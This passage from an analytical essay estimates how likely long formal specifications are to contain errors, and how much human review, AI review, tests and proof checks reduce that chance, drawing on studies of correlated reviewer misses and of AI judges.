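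Suppose there is a 5% chance that the search could not have found any errors. If every author has a 2% error rate per clause, the search most likely found nothing because it could not find errors, and the chance that the specification contains an error is still 96%. If some authors are careful and others careless, a careful author is the more likely explanation for the clean result, and the chance of an error is 38%.

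## How low must the rate per clause be, and can checking reach it?

One can also run the compounding formula backwards. Let α be the largest chance of an error that a project will accept in a whole specification. Setting 1 − (1 − p)^n equal to α and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n) ≈ α/n

For 300 clauses and an α of 5%, p is 0.017%, or about one wrong clause in 5,850. The 2% rate in the running example is 117 times as high. The table gives the highest acceptable error rate per clause for other lengths and other values of α.

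| Accepted chance of at least one error | 50 clauses | 300 clauses | 1,000 clauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.4% | 0.23% | 0.069% |
| 5% | 0.10% | 0.017% | 0.0051% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.0034% | 0.0010% |

Keeping p at α/n is enough even if errors are not independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the clauses' error rates. If errors come in groups of ten, p can be ten times higher, at 0.17%, which is still only about a twelfth of 2%. Even 0.5%, the low value for finished clauses, is about 30 times too high if errors are independent. Almost all of the improvement would have to come from checking.

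### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose each reviewer independently finds a share d of the errors, the author fixes every error found, and nobody breaks a correct clause. Each reviewer leaves a share 1 − d of the errors, so k reviewers reduce the initial error rate p to p(1 − d)^k. If d is 60%, successive reviewers lower a 2% rate to 0.8%, 0.32%, 0.13%, 0.051%, 0.020% and 0.008%. Five reviewers just miss the target, leaving a 6% chance of an error somewhere in the 300 clauses. Six reviewers leave a 2.4% chance.

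| Share of errors each reviewer finds | Reviewers needed, starting from 2% | Reviewers needed, starting from 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22 | 26 |
| 40% | 10 | 12 |
| 60% | 6 | 7 |
| 80% | 3 | 4 |
| 95% | 2 | 2 |

The 60% is the average share of errors found in nine spreadsheet inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants, as reported in Panko's 2016 paper. For one person inspecting program code, that paper gives only 20 to 40%. Panko's *Thinking is Bad*, from 2008, gives higher figures for code inspection, 40 to 60% for one person and 70 to 80% for groups. Three people who each found 40 to 60% of errors independently would together find 78 to 94%, so the figure for groups suggests that inspectors tend to miss the same errors.

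Even experienced checkers miss many errors. In one study that Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet users inspected faster than others but found no more errors. In another, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Nobody found all 14, fewer than one in ten found the three hardest, and more than 40% missed even the simplest errors.

The share of errors that checking finds depends heavily on the kind of error. Panko roughly estimates that inspectors find 85 to 99% of slips such as typing mistakes, 40 to 60% of wrong formulas, and almost none of the errors in the underlying model, which include wrong requirements and omissions. In a specification, a mistyped sensor name is a slip, while a missing exception is an omission. If a reviewer reads only the clause, nothing in the text shows that the exception is missing.

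### Errors that no reviewer can see

Suppose a share b of errors is invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer finds a share d of the rest. The error rate after k reviewers is then:

p × (b + (1 − b)(1 − d)^k)

Each additional reviewer shrinks only the second term. If a tenth of errors are invisible to reviewers, the rate cannot fall below 0.2%, which leaves a 45% chance of an error in 300 clauses even after a hundred reviewers. That chance falls to 5% only if fewer than one error in a hundred is invisible.

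If errors in different clauses are independent, a long specification almost certainly contains one, but if reviewers' misses are independent, a few reviewers can remove nearly all the errors. Anyone who doubts the 99.8% figure because one misconception can spoil many clauses should also doubt the calculation for six reviewers, because colleagues with the same training may share the misconception.

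Sometimes the two kinds of dependence partly offset each other. If the invisible errors all come from misconceptions that each spoil ten clauses, there are only 30 chances for an invisible error, each with a probability of 0.2%, and the chance of at least one is 5.8% rather than 45%. But a specification with one of these misconceptions would have ten wrong clauses, all of which passed every review.

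### Why independent people make the same mistakes

The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote on their outputs. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work. They accepted each program only after it had passed 200 random tests, then ran every version on a million more.

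Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, but this happened on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer once the computer rounds the numbers. Some advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

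Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen without any contact between the programmers. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. If their failures were independent, it would be the square of the average of θ(x). The first exceeds the second by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Differences between authors made errors in separate clauses look correlated in the same way.

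Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the argument to checking. Here θ(i) is the chance that one review misses fault i. If the reviews of any given fault are independent, the chance that k reviews all miss a randomly chosen fault is the average of θ(i)^k, which is at least the kth power of the average θ(i). Repeating one kind of review therefore leaves, on average, at least as many faults as we would predict by treating all faults as equally hard to find. A fault that the first reviewer missed is probably a hard one, so the second is more likely to miss it too.

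They illustrated this with two railway-signalling programs that each contained eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students read the code to check it, and 36 tested what the programs did. Readers missed 43% of the faults on average, so two independent readings would both miss 18%. Because some faults were harder to find than others, the actual figure was 24%. One reading and one test together missed only 19%, although testers on their own did slightly worse than readers. Readers missed 70% of the faults in code for certain parts of a train's route, while testers missed only 29% of them, but readers did better on the other faults.

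The same data give the result for six reviews. The last column of the table applies each result to the running example.

| Six reviews | Share of errors missed | Chance of an error left in 300 clauses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six readings, if all faults were equally hard | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| Six readings, with the actual differences in difficulty | 6.4% | 32% |
| Three readings and three tests | 1.3% | 7.6% |

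These numbers are rough because they come from only 16 faults, but the first two rows still differ by a factor of about ten in the errors left, even though no reviewer influenced another. Replacing three of the readings with tests removes most of that difference. Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if two methods are equally good when applied twice, applying each once is better than applying either twice. For clauses, the nearest thing to a test would be to take an example of the system's behaviour and have a person judge whether the specification should allow it.

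### Do AI reviewers miss the same errors?

AI reviewers are cheap enough to use by the dozen, so what matters most is how much their misses overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI judges label the same items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. For k judges with an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

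These nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation, ρ, could never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. This measure suits panels that vote, but in a review one correct objection can be enough, so it is more relevant how often every judge is wrong. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

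Using a different type of AI may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and a decision model, another kind of automated judge, grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested review more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Some of the experiment's records were also poorly documented, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain. If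 reviewers found 57% of the errors in the running example, the chance of at least one remaining would still be 93%.

Other tests give much higher detection rates. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmud in which twelve current models judged matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. At a 3.5% miss rate, the chance that an error remains somewhere in 300 clauses would be 19% after one review and less than 1% after two independent reviews.

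The same models also raised false alarms, rejecting between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. In the running example, a reviewer at the upper end would object to about 173 of the 294 correct clauses. If the author wrongly changed 1% of those in response, that would add 1.7 errors on average, compared with the 0.2 that the reviewer had missed. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' tests on Lean statements with known faults, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were right.

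A false alarm may still do much less harm than a miss. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FYAN*, point out that a false alarm leads to one more attempt at writing the statement, while later work may build on an undetected wrong statement. In their system, a language model first works out the logical structure of the English text. An ordinary program then splits both the English and the Lean versions into objects, assumptions and claims, and the model pairs them up. An assumption missing from the Lean version has no partner, which exposes the omission. The program, not the model, decides whether the statement passes.

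On 300 statements, this audit caught 78% of the unfaithful ones, while the same model caught 64% when simply asked for a verdict. The team had relabelled the statements using the audit's own strict standard, which may favour the audit. With the original labels, the gap was only 87% to 82%. Running the audit repeatedly would probably not find the rest. In all 46 of its misses on the new labels, the model had classed a real difference as a harmless change of notation, and a second run could easily do the same. Vasileva's retries helped language models far less than they would have if the attempts were independent, which suggests the same difficulty.

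### Proofs that a clause is wrong

Unlike reviewers, satisfiability and vacuity checks find every error of certain narrow kinds, provided the computation finishes, and no errors of other kinds. How much they lower the error rate depends on how common those kinds are. Of the 185 unprovable or simplified statements that Ospanov and colleagues found in miniF2F, only 16 were impossible to prove. If automatic checks caught the same share of errors in clauses, they would lower the rate from 2% to about 1.8%. They take little enough effort to be worth running anyway, but they cannot replace reading the clauses.

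Attempted proofs, like those that exposed errors in Ye and colleagues' specifications, go further because they can show, for example, that two specifications conflict. One such pair concerned Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary text. The first required programs to accept the equals sign as padding, and the second required them to reject a range of characters that includes the equals sign. People had reviewed both specifications, but an agent proved in one line that no program could satisfy both.

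The overlap between the two AI auditors' findings gives an estimate of how many defects both missed. They found 33 and 30 defects, with 25 in common, so if they searched independently, the total would be about 33 × 30/25, or 40, two more than the 38 they found between them. Ecologists use the same method to estimate a fish population from two catches. It fails if neither auditor can detect some kinds of defect, such as clauses that are too weak but have no disproof. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot ensure that a specification is complete or means what its author intended.

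Repairs need checking too. For four specifications about very long strings of bits, the team's first correction was wrong, and the second auditor rejected it. After the final repair, the team proved that the reference program satisfied each corrected specification, which is stronger evidence than another failed search for a counterexample. In the model of review, if one fix in ten is wrong, the effect is the same as lowering d from 60% to 54%.

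An AI auditor that reads for meaning can find errors that have no disproof. Audits that combined such reading with tests of special cases found mistakes in 11 of the 50 theorem statements by Browning and colleagues after expert review. This suggests that AI and human reviewers miss partly different errors, though it doesn't show how many both would miss.

### Fewer clauses to get right

Reducing the number of clauses lowers the chance of an error even if people are no more careful. Cutting the running example from 300 clauses to 30 lowers it from 99.8% to 45%. Getting below 5% by cutting alone would mean keeping only two clauses, but a shorter specification also needs less review. If each independent reviewer finds 60% of errors, getting below 5% takes three reviewers for 30 clauses and six for 300. If a tenth of errors are ones no reviewer can find, the same cut lowers the chance that the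 specification contains such an error from 45% to 5.8%.

Merging ten clauses into one long clause doesn't count as a reduction, because the author still has to make the same decisions. It may also make errors harder to find, since Panko found that spreadsheet inspectors caught fewer errors in longer formulas. Deleting a requirement that the system needs guarantees an error of omission, whereas the clause might have been written correctly.

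A better method is to have a computer derive some clauses from others. In the four-clause pump specification, the rule that the pump never runs with its door open follows from two other clauses, so people need to get only those two right. Suppose a team writes 30 general clauses and a program proves that 270 detailed ones follow from them. The detailed clauses then can't change what the specification allows, even if some of them aren't what the author meant. But general clauses may be harder to write. If their error rate is 20%, the expected number of errors is 6, the same as for 300 clauses at 2%.

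Teams can also reuse definitions that many other people have checked, as Browning and colleagues did with Lean's shared library. An error in a popular definition would spoil every clause that uses it, but people would also have more chances to notice it. Even a correct definition may not be the one the author needs, so someone must still check the choice.

### Could anyone confirm a rate of 0.017%?

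A team that combined all these methods and believed it had reached the target would still have to examine about 17,500 finished clauses and find no errors to be 95% confident that its error rate was no higher than 0.017%. That is 58 specifications of 300 clauses each, and the examination would have to catch nearly every error. Knight and Leveson could run a million tests because they had a trusted program to supply the right answers. The meaning of a clause can be checked only against the judgement of people, who also make the errors.

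In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly argue that statistical methods cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They also argue that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently at those rates. A team could measure that each of its six reviewers finds 60% of planted errors, but the claim that together they find 99.6% would rest mostly on the assumption that they miss errors independently.
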